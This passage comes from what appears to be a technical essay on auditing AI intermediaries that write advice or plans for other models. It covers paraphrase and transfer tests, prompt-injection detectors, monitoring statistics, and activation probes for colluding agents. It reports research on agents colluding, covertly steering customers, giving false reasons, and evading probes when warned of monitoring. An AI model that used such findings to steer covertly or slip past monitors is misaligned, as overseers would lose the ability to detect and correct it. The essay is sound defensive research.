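Suppose the model recommends the camera in 12% of 200 answers under the paraphrases. The residual effect is then 45 − 12 = 33 percentage points, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{200} + \frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{200}} \approx 0.042$$

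or about 4 points. The true residual probably lies between 25 and 41 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The paraphrases raise the rate by only 2 points over no advice at all, which could easily be noise. Nearly all of the effect therefore comes from the exact wording, and an employee who read the advice would probably have approved it.

If the rate under the paraphrases were 43% instead, the residual would be 2 points with a standard error of about 5, so there would be no sign of a wording effect. The meaning would account for nearly all 35 points, and a careful reader should be able to find the reason in the text. It might be the customer's wish for a light camera or a plain instruction to push this particular camera. Advice with a small residual could still be harmful, so the auditor should examine its content instead of its phrasing.

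Real wording effects can be even larger than in this example. In *LLM Whisperer*, Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues (2024) swapped words for synonyms in questions about products and social topics, choosing the combinations most likely to make a model mention a target, such as a brand. Across six small open models, the largest increase in mentions was 78.3 points. In a user study, people could not distinguish the altered questions from the originals.

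### How many paraphrases, and who writes them

Lin and colleagues also found that ordinary paraphrases of a shopping question could produce quite different answers. The average difference in how often a model mentioned a brand ranged from 3.6 to 18.6 points, depending on the model. In the most extreme case, a model never mentioned Instant Pot in response to one question about pressure cookers and always mentioned it in response to another. But the two questions asked for different features, which probably explains part of that gap.

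The 4-point standard error in the camera example assumes that all the paraphrases work equally well. Suppose their true rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the auditor uses all 200 runs on one paraphrase, the standard error of the residual is about 11 points. Spreading the same runs over ten paraphrases reduces it to about 5 points.

The auditor should also look at the ten rates separately. If they range from 2% to 50%, the original's 45% may be an ordinary result from a model that is very sensitive to wording. If all ten lie between 8% and 16%, the original stands out, and someone or something may have selected its wording for the effect.

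An auditor wants paraphrases that keep a prompt's meaning but change its wording, and checking them takes some care. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used Claude 3 Opus to write four variants of each prompt and checked them with human readers, other language models and an automatic measure of similarity. The automatic measure scored similarity in meaning at 0.93 out of 1, while word overlap was only 0.38. But the human readers' average rating for whether two prompts asked for the same task was 76 out of 100, so paraphrases that pass an automatic check may still differ in ways people notice.

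If the advice openly tells the model to recommend the camera and the paraphraser drops that sentence, the rate will fall and the auditor will mistake a plain instruction for a wording effect. A paraphrasing model may also obey the text instead of rewording it. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026) tested paraphrasing as a defence against prompt injection in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, and the paraphrasing model carried out the injected task in 82.7% of cases. Advice is full of instructions, so the auditor should expect the same problem and read the paraphrases before using them.

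The paraphraser should also be unrelated to the intermediary. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. One language model removed unfaithful paraphrases, and a second rejected only about 2% of the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the paraphrases. It chose dolphins 19 points more often than a copy trained on neutral paraphrases, and eagles 11 points more often, though the effects for three other animals were small or uncertain. These effects came from fine-tuning, so they don't show that a single biased paraphrase would sway a downstream model. But a faithful paraphrase can evidently carry traces of its writer's preferences. If the intermediary or a closely related model wrote the paraphrases, they might repeat the wording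 effect the auditor is looking for.

### Choosing the behaviour in advance

The residual effect depends on which outcome $f$ measures. Advice whose wording promotes an extended warranty could have no residual effect on camera recommendations, so an auditor who counted only cameras would miss the promotion. An auditor could sensibly start by measuring whatever the advisor's supplier profits from, or whatever the training reward measured.

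Checking more behaviours can catch more hidden steering, but it also produces more false alarms. If an auditor checks 100 behaviours and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about five will look suspicious even when the text is harmless. To keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5%, the auditor could count only residuals above 3.5 standard errors, or about 17 points if the standard error is 5 points. That threshold would catch the 33-point residual in the example but miss a real effect of 10 points. The auditor could instead search with one set of runs and confirm the most suspicious behaviours with a fresh set, which takes more runs but allows a lower threshold.

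The scoring method can also make a prompt's wording seem to matter more than it does. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and traced much of their apparent sensitivity to rigid scoring, which marked correct answers wrong when a model phrased them differently. Differences between prompts shrank when a language model did the scoring. A language model judge helps with open-ended answers, but *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that such judges are inconsistent when their instructions are reworded. The auditor should therefore give the judge identical instructions for every version of the advice. The auditor can count camera recommendations without a judge, using a list of the camera's names that includes nicknames and model numbers.

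### Giving the text to a different model

If a prompt works because of its meaning, it should probably help other capable models too. The table shows how far published gains carried over from the model used in training to other models.

| Task and measure | Model used in training | Change on that model | Other model | Change on the other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax returns, accuracy | GPT-4.1 mini | +12.0 points | GPT-5.2 | +18.4 points |
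| Kalamang translation, chrF | GPT-4o mini | +12.7 | GPT-5 | +1.6 |
| Kalamang translation, chrF | GPT-4o mini | +12.7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | +4.9 |
| Software, average steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | −4.7 | Gemini 3 Pro | −5.4 |
| Software, average steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | −4.7 | GPT-5 | −1.0 |
| Logic puzzles, accuracy | gpt-oss-20b | +16.8 points | gpt-oss-120b | +12.3 points |
| Logic puzzles, accuracy | gpt-oss-20b | +16.8 points | gpt-5-nano | +1.2 points |
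| Logic puzzles, accuracy | gpt-oss-20b | +16.8 points | GPT-5.4 nano | −2.7 points |
| Logic puzzles, accuracy | gpt-oss-20b | +16.8 points | Claude Haiku 4.5 | −1.7 points |
| Logic puzzles, accuracy | gpt-oss-20b | +16.8 points | Gemma 4 | −3.4 points |

The tax, translation and software results come from Asawa and colleagues, whose advisors also helped stronger models and models from other companies. Their advisor on review length raised the reward for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.433 to 0.836, though GPT-4o mini had reached 0.94 with the same advisor. Asawa and colleagues expect an advisor to help its original model most, because the advice is tailored to that model. The tax result is an exception, but its test set was small.

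Singhal and colleagues found that a model's skill at writing prompts for logic puzzles carried over well to a larger model of the same family but not to the others. For each new model, the writer received ten of that model's own traces and wrote fresh prompts, so it did worse with the others even though the traces showed their mistakes. The study didn't test whether a particular prompt transfers. To test that, an auditor should give both models exactly the same prompt.

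A failed transfer doesn't prove that a text has a hidden effect. GPT-5 gained little from the translation advice partly because it could already translate Kalamang nearly as well as a human expert, so it had little left to learn. A prompt may also address a weakness that the other model doesn't have. Telling a model to trace every step might help one that skips steps and waste the time of one that doesn't. Chance matters as well. On gpt-5-nano, the best of ten prompts from the same writer gained 8.5 points while the average gained only 1.2, so the failure of one prompt says little. (The best of ten also looks somewhat better than it is, because luck helps decide which prompt comes first.)

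Successful transfer doesn't prove that a text is safe either, because models can share quirks, as Boix-Adsera and Tessler found with their animal lists. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a similar effect in training data, where sets of human-preference data that looked unrelated to flattery or misaligned behaviour increased those traits in several models trained on them.

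An auditor can learn more from a transfer test by also testing paraphrases of the prompt. If the prompt works on both models but only in its original wording, it probably relies on a quirk they share. If it works on only one model and the paraphrases work equally well there, it more likely supplies information that the other model already has.

### Detectors built for prompt injection

Running these tests on every piece of advice would be slow, so a company might prefer a prompt-injection detector, a small model that estimates how likely a text is to contain an attack. A detector's *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless texts that it flags, and its *false-negative rate* is the share of attacks that it misses.

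In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors on three benchmarks. AgentDojo and τ-bench contain the results AI agents get from tools such as calendars and shop databases, and BIPIA contains emails, tables and code. The table shows five of the detectors. For the last three columns, Liu set each detector to flag 1% of harmless texts.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo texts flagged at the normal setting | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
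|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta, larger version) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard was the best of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and nearly useless on AgentDojo. Its training data included more than a thousand BIPIA texts, though none of the attacks in Liu's main test. The data also included most of the τ-bench attacks as short prompts, but PIGuard caught those no more often than attacks it had not been trained on. The detectors seem to learn to recognize a certain type of suspicious document more than the attack itself. Liu's attacks came from public benchmarks and were not adapted to the detectors, so a determined attacker would probably do better against all of them.

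Even a good detector would give many false alarms where attacks are rare. If 10 of a tax service's 10,000 daily pieces of advice contained a covert instruction, a detector with Horizon-Labs' AgentDojo rates would catch about eight of them and flag about 100 harmless ones. Retraining on known attacks can increase false alarms. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), retraining cut successful attacks on one type of web agent from 91.5% to 0% but raised false alarms from 1.1% to 38.9%. On another type of agent, false alarms reached 76.7%. A low score can also mislead, because software may treat it as evidence of safety. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) focuses on attacks that receive such scores.

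Detectors also rely mostly on finding commands that look out of place, but an intermediary's advice consists largely of commands. Datta and colleagues' tool SONAR removes sentences that contradict the trusted instruction or read like commands. On one benchmark it cut successful injections to under 2%, but it lowered performance on harmless texts by an average of 4.3 points. If it were applied to an intermediary's advice, it might delete most of the useful sentences and keep a factual-sounding one praising a particular camera, since that contradicts nothing the shop has asked for.

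An operator could instead give a general language model the shop's rules and ask whether the advice breaks any of them. Liu's results suggest that the question needs careful wording. One general model, asked mainly about unauthorised actions, caught just 1% of the attacks that changed how a model answered the user's own question, which were the attacks most like covert product promotion. *PVDetector* (2026) looks for violations of an agent's specific policy, which is closer to what the shop needs. It sets the alarm threshold using 100 harmless queries for each agent. That is a small sample, since a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would flag at most one of the 100 about a fifth of the time.

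### Manipulation in plain words

These methods are weakest against a false or slanted claim in ordinary language. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), language models chose between a real brand and an invented one with identical specifications. The real brand had a neutral description, and the invented brand had persuasive copy. Obvious sales pressure, such as a warning of limited stock, overcame the real brand's advantage only 10% to 13% of the time. Claims that looked like evidence, such as made-up clinical trials or customer testimonials, did so 50% to 73% of the time.

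Suppose the camera advisor writes that independent laboratory tests found this camera the most reliable in its class, and no such tests exist. The auditor would see a large effect when running the model with and without the advice, and could probably trace it to the claim by deleting sentences. But every faithful paraphrase would repeat the claim, so the residual effect would be close to zero. The claim would probably persuade other downstream models too, and a detector would find no command in it. The auditor would have to look for the laboratory tests to discover that the claim is false.

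## Auditing the intermediary itself

An operator can read a reusable prompt once, test it and keep using the same text. A per-query intermediary may write something new each time, so approving its past advice is little assurance about what it will write next. The auditor has to judge a *policy*, the rule stored in the weights that determines how likely each text is for a given query. Nobody can read a policy directly, but an auditor can sample what the intermediary writes, study how its developers trained it, examine its internal activity, or look for patterns across thousands of texts.

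### How many texts to read

Suppose an advisor steers improperly in a share $p$ of queries. The chance that $n$ random queries include no such case is $(1-p)^n$, so to see at least one case with 95% probability the auditor needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of steering, an auditor needs to check 149 queries if steering occurs in 2% of them and 2,995 if it occurs in 0.1%. At a minute per text, the reading takes about two and a half hours or 50 hours, respectively. If the auditor finds no steering in 2,995 queries, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000, but not that the advisor never steers. At a tax service handling 10,000 returns a day, a rate just under that limit could still mean nearly ten bad pieces of advice every day.

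The calculation holds only if the auditor recognises every case they read. At the 2% rate, an auditor who notices only one case in ten would need to read 1,497 texts instead of 149. If the advisor steers through exact wording or omission, the auditor may recognise nothing, however many texts they read.

Testing the intermediary with made-up queries assumes that it behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Made-up queries are probably tidier than real ones, and a model can respond to them differently even if nobody planned it. Sampling from the logs of real queries avoids this problem because the intermediary gave its advice before the audit. But past logs provide little evidence about next month's version, or about a backdoor whose trigger no customer has used yet.

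Random sampling is inefficient if the auditor already suspects which customers are affected. Suppose all the improper advice goes to customers asking about one rare deduction, who make up 1% of all customers. An overall rate of 0.1% is then a rate of 10% among those customers, and checking 29 of their queries would give a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

Some steering, such as treating trusting and sceptical users differently, shows up only in comparisons. The auditor could take 100 real queries and submit each one twice, changing only the user's history from trusting to sceptical. Suppose the advisor calls the user's worry well founded in 70 of the trusting versions and 40 of the sceptical ones. The 30-point gap is about 4.5 times its standard error, so the auditor has found the rule without identifying any individual text as bad.

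### Checking continuously

A per-query intermediary runs for months, and an auditor who repeats an ordinary statistical test every day will sooner or later get a false alarm by chance. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, describe a standard remedy, though they leave large-scale testing of it to future work. The monitor starts with a score of $W_0 = 1$ and multiplies it by a factor $E_t$ after each query:

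$$W_t = E_t\, W_{t-1}$$

When nothing is wrong, if the factor averages at most 1 regardless of what has happened so far, the chance that the score *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$.

For example, suppose an approved tax advisor mentions a paid add-on in 2% of queries, and the operator wants to know whether a new version mentions it in 4%. Each mention doubles the score, and each query without one multiplies it by $0.96/0.98 \approx 0.98$. If the rate is still 2%, the score has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. If the rate is 4%, the score reaches 100 after roughly 580 queries, or about an hour and a half at 10,000 queries a day. The operator should restart the score with every new version, because a long period at the 2% rate pushes it so low that a later increase would take far longer to detect. The operator also has to investigate any alarm, since the rate might have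 risen only because a filing deadline was near.

### Training records and written reasoning

An operator with access to the intermediary's training can start by reading the reward, which is usually short and shows which problems to check for. If the reward is for sales, for example, the operator can check whether the model pressures customers. The Conductor's reward covers only the plan's layout and the final answer, so nothing in it discourages the orchestrator from withholding information from a worker.

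The texts written during training are also worth keeping. Asawa and colleagues calculate that training on 200 examples for 20 passes, with eight pieces of advice per example in each pass, makes 32,000 calls to the downstream model. A developer who saved every piece of advice with its score could look for phrases associated with high scores. A record this large might be enough to detect a small effect from a fairly common phrase, although changes in the advisor's style during training would make the comparison less reliable.

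If the operator also has the model from before training, it can calculate for each logged text

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}$$

and read the texts with the highest values first. These are the texts that training made much more likely. Most will probably be innocent, such as advice in a newly learned format. But if the trained advisor is a thousand times likelier than the original to praise one brand of camera, someone should find out why.

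Many intermediaries also write out their reasoning. Nielsen and colleagues have the Conductor reason in ordinary text before it lists subtasks, workers and permissions. The workers never receive this reasoning, so it gives the operator information that the workers' prompts may not contain. The reward doesn't score the reasoning directly, so training doesn't push it to look innocent or to be accurate. The review advisor that invented a reason for Matei's preference shows that an intermediary's stated reasons can be false.

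In a more striking example, Rose and colleagues ran an experiment in which two agents had to check each other's work, but a bug kept them from sending enough information to do it properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent colluded by the researchers' definition. Another model read the agents' justifications and reflections and found the collusion stated in only two of those rounds. The researchers aren't sure how much of it was deliberate. If an agent simply judged badly, it had no plan to write down, and the same could be true of an intermediary that has learned a bad habit from its reward.

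Penalising suspicious reasoning during training could teach the intermediary to keep the behaviour but stop mentioning it in its reasoning, so it seems wiser to use the reasoning for auditing and leave it out of the reward.

### Probes on internal activity

A *probe* is a small classifier that estimates some property, such as whether a model is lying, from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes and generates text. Using a probe requires access to the model's weights. Operators often have this access for the intermediary, which may be a small open model, even when the downstream model is closed.

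The closest research looks for collusion within groups of agents. Rose and colleagues built a benchmark called NARCBench, in which four agents debate a decision and vote on it. In half the runs, some of the agents first agree in a private channel to push for a particular outcome. The researchers trained a probe to find a direction $d$ in the activations that separates colluding agents from honest ones. Each agent then gets the score

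$$s_j = z_j \cdot d$$

where $z_j$ is its activations, and one of several rules combines the scores for the group. The simplest takes the highest score.

Success is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a random colluding case scores higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On new subject areas within the voting task, all four models tested reached 1.00. The best methods also reached 0.99 to 1.00 on a blackjack game in which one agent counted cards and signalled the count to another through table talk, although the probes had not been trained on that game. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and some examples, caught 11 of the 20 colluding runs.

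The probes did worse on six other kinds of task, including sabotaged code reviews and slanted news. With a false alarm rate of 1% on honest runs, the best method on Llama 3.1 70B caught only 38% of the colluding ones. In the experiment where agents checked each other's work without being told to collude, the best AUROC was 0.73, and three of the five methods did no better than guessing.

It is also unclear what the near-perfect scores measure. Every colluder in NARCBench's voting task had received an instruction to collude, and no honest agent had. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) added agents that received the same instruction and refused. A probe built using NARCBench's method could not distinguish these refusers from real colluders (AUROC 0.46). A better probe, trained with refusers among its honest examples, separated them perfectly and caught 86% of collusion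 attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. But it was mostly detecting the instruction. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction from the text and ran the same messages through the model again, the probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

Agents then received identical instructions, and each decided whether to join in. A probe trained on those choices could tell agents that joined from those that refused, with an AUROC of 0.98 on new scenarios, so the activations contain some information about the decision. The probe was much weaker as an alarm. Even its best version caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

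Mohsin and Rahman also told the agents that a monitor was examining their messages and internal state, and the share of attempts caught by a probe-based alarm fell from 87% to 71%. When they also told the colluders to evade detection, the alarm caught 55%. Resetting the alarm's threshold recovered much of the loss, but these agents were only following a prompt, and agents trained to evade a probe might do better.

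### Goals stored in the weights

An intermediary that has learned from its reward to steer has no instruction for a probe to detect. In their most relevant experiment, Mohsin and Rahman therefore put the goal in the weights. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on colluders' replies, with the instruction to collude removed, and another on the replies of agents that had coordinated honestly. They then gave both copies the same honest prompt. In a pilot, the first copy voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time and the second never did.

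A probe trained only on agents with explicit instructions separated the two copies almost perfectly (AUROC 0.995). It worked nearly as well on messages written before any colluding agents had argued for their option in public. But at its old threshold, it raised false alarms in 21% of runs with the honest copy and 28% with the original model. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms, but it caught only 14% of the colluding runs.

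This is encouraging for auditors, but the test covered only ten scenarios, and the probe may have detected traces of the colluders' writing style rather than a goal. Other attempts have had mixed results. Mohsin and Rahman report that Cooney and colleagues (2026) and Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) used probes to detect models that had a hidden goal and denied it. Haralambiev (2026) found that a model trained to believe in its harmful goal could evade such probes. Boxo and colleagues (2025) trained probes on generic examples, but the probes' performance fell to near chance on a behaviour built into the model's weights.

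The main lesson for auditing an intermediary is that the auditor needs a good honest model to compare it with. The model from before training is a poor choice because even useful training changes it. It would be better to train a second intermediary on the same task, with a reward and data that the operator trusts, and use it to set the threshold. A second training run is practical for a system as small as RLPE.

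A habit learned from reward could still be harder to find than a planted goal. A probe for colluding agents may depend on some internal sign that they are working against the group. An advisor that learned to flatter users because flattery was rewarded may have no such sign, since nothing in its training marked flattery as wrong.

### Patterns in behaviour

Auditors can also ignore the intermediary's words and internals and measure who benefits. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, did this for teams of agents sharing a job, such as transferring hospital patients or assigning software tickets. In these tasks the researchers can calculate each agent's *regret*, which is how much better that agent could have done by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. If $\bar\delta$ is the average regret of a group, the advantage of a suspected coalition is

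$$\text{advantage} = \bar\delta_{\text{others}} - \bar\delta_{\text{coalition}}$$

A positive value means the suspects came closer to their own best outcomes than the others did. A language model separately rated the agents' messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a secret channel without telling them to misuse it, and repeated this with 19 models. The pair's advantage rose in 11 models, which is weak evidence by itself because 19 coin tosses would give at least 11 heads about a third of the time. The researchers also acknowledge that a second channel lets two agents coordinate better for innocent reasons. The message rating rose by a full point or more in only two models. When the researchers told the pair to favour themselves, each measure rose in 15 models.

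The disagreement between the two measures matters more for auditing, because an auditor who only reads advice and one who only measures outcomes could easily flag different systems. Models with a larger advantage did not tend to have more suspicious messages, and some agents wrote plans to collude but then acted cooperatively.

A camera shop could adapt the method in *Colosseum* by asking an expert to pick the best camera in stock for each of 1,000 past customers. It would then compare those picks with the assistant's recommendations and check whether the mistakes favoured the advisor's supplier. The method requires knowing both the suspects and the best possible result. The shop has an obvious suspect, but which camera is best is partly a matter of opinion.

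In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent controlling shared resources achieved their goals more reliably than those that didn't. An orchestrator has at least as much control, since it determines what every worker does and sees, so it probably needs stricter checks than an advisor to a single model.

An auditor who doesn't know whom to suspect can look for statistical dependence that shouldn't be there. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, from August 2026, proposes a detector for agents whose internals the auditor can't inspect. It combines several signals, including whether agents' messages predict outcomes across repeated runs, whether shuffling the agents' identities changes the result, and whether the timing of messages or the order of tool calls looks unusual. The paper's results tables contain placeholder numbers, so there is no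 evidence yet of how well the detector works.

Its limit on detection does hold, because it follows from older mathematics. Let $\varepsilon$ be the KL divergence between honest and colluding behaviour, this time with natural logarithms. If a test raises false alarms at rate $\alpha$, the share of collusion it catches is at most

$$\alpha + \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.005$, no test can catch more than 6%. But evidence accumulates, as it does with repeated hidden signals, and over 100 independent decisions the limit rises to 51%. A detector that resets every session discards this evidence, and the paper warns that colluders could exploit that by spreading a message over several sessions.

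The downstream model is supposed to follow the intermediary's advice, so its output will normally depend on that advice. The auditor therefore has to pick a feature of the advice that shouldn't matter. In the contract example, the auditor could compare how many risky clauses the model flagged when the advice contained "kindly" and when it didn't. The auditor would then shuffle the "kindly" labels many times among contracts of similar type and length, and check whether the real gap is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones. If it is, the intermediary may still simply use "kindly" more often for safer contracts, so the next step would be to test the wording directly by paraphrasing the advice.

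### Designs that are easier to audit

Developers can also design the system so that there is less to audit. The table lists seven such design choices and the closest tests of each. Most of these tests measured something other than hidden steering by a trained intermediary.

| Design choice | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable prompt instead of advice for each query | Asawa and colleagues: task performance | 58.4% against 76.8% on tax returns; 33.0 against 45.8 on translation |
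| Fixed options instead of free text | Nielsen and colleagues: task performance | The Conductor's free-form plans beat systems that choose from preset options |
| KL penalty | Kong and colleagues: readable prompts | Prompts stayed readable, but there was no comparison without the penalty |
| Paraphrasing before delivery | Mathew and colleagues: hidden messages | Collusion could survive it |
| Downstream model answers first | Asawa and colleagues: accuracy with an untrained advisor | Accuracy still fell from 64.8% to 52.0% |
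| Marking text as untrusted | Zhao and colleagues: fake feedback to a prompt optimizer | The rise in harmful answers shrank from 0.23 to 0.07 |
| Inspecting private messages | Nakamura and colleagues: collusion over a secret channel | Collusion fell significantly |

A reusable prompt is the easiest to audit, but it performs much worse on some tasks. The real loss may be smaller than the table shows, because GEPA wrote the reusable prompts and another method might have written better ones. As a compromise, people could review 50 prompts in advance and let the intermediary choose among them. The auditor could test every prompt thoroughly and then tally which customers receive each one. The choice of prompt could carry at most $\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$ bits of hidden information per query.

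A form with fixed fields works in a similar way. Four fields with five allowed values each give 625 possible pieces of advice, and a program can check all of them against the shop's rules. The steganalysis paper argues, without measurements, that interfaces which accept only structured input leave less room for hidden messages. The Conductor's plans are partly structured, so a program could check which workers it uses and what information they may receive, but the subtasks are free text. Nielsen and colleagues' comparison suggests that giving up free text would reduce performance, although the systems they compared also differed in other ways.

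A length limit gives the auditor less to read and the intermediary fewer wording choices to exploit. In the software experiment by Asawa and colleagues, useful advice became shorter during training even without one, so a limit might not make the advice much less useful there. But it would not stop a harmful instruction that fits in one sentence.

A KL penalty slows learning, but it makes auditing easier. It keeps the trained model close to the original, so fewer texts stand out when the auditor compares the two, and those few are easier to investigate.

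Paraphrasing every text before delivery requires another model call per query and would remove any benefit the downstream model got from the exact wording.

Having the downstream model answer once before it receives any advice gives the auditor a before-and-after record for every query, although it didn't protect the model from bad advice. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the advice changes the recommended camera in 1,500 of 10,000 conversations, moving 900 customers towards one brand and 100 away from it. The shop would have good reason to investigate, even without running any special tests. Getting the first answer requires an extra call to the downstream model on every query.

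Labelling the text as advice rather than as the operator's instruction could lead the downstream model to ignore good advice as well as bad. Strong models may be especially prone to this, since they rarely requested advice when it was optional. An operator could measure this effect by giving the model the same advice with and without the label.

Most of these checks depend on logs. A useful log would record the query, the full advice, any written reasoning, the access lists, the downstream model's answers before and after the advice, and the exact version of each model. It should also link sessions from the same intermediary, so that auditors can combine weak evidence across sessions. Chu includes a schema for logging agents' actions, which would make it easier for outside auditors to compare systems.

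Customers of a service like Fugu would need the supplier to open those logs, or at least the part covering their own requests. The supplier might object that competitors could copy its methods from the instructions, and that logs containing customers' documents are a privacy risk. An independent auditor who reads the logs under a confidentiality agreement would address some of these objections, though customers would then have to trust the auditor. The auditor could also compare advice across many customers, which might reveal patterns too weak to find in any single customer's log, such as a small push towards one supplier's products.
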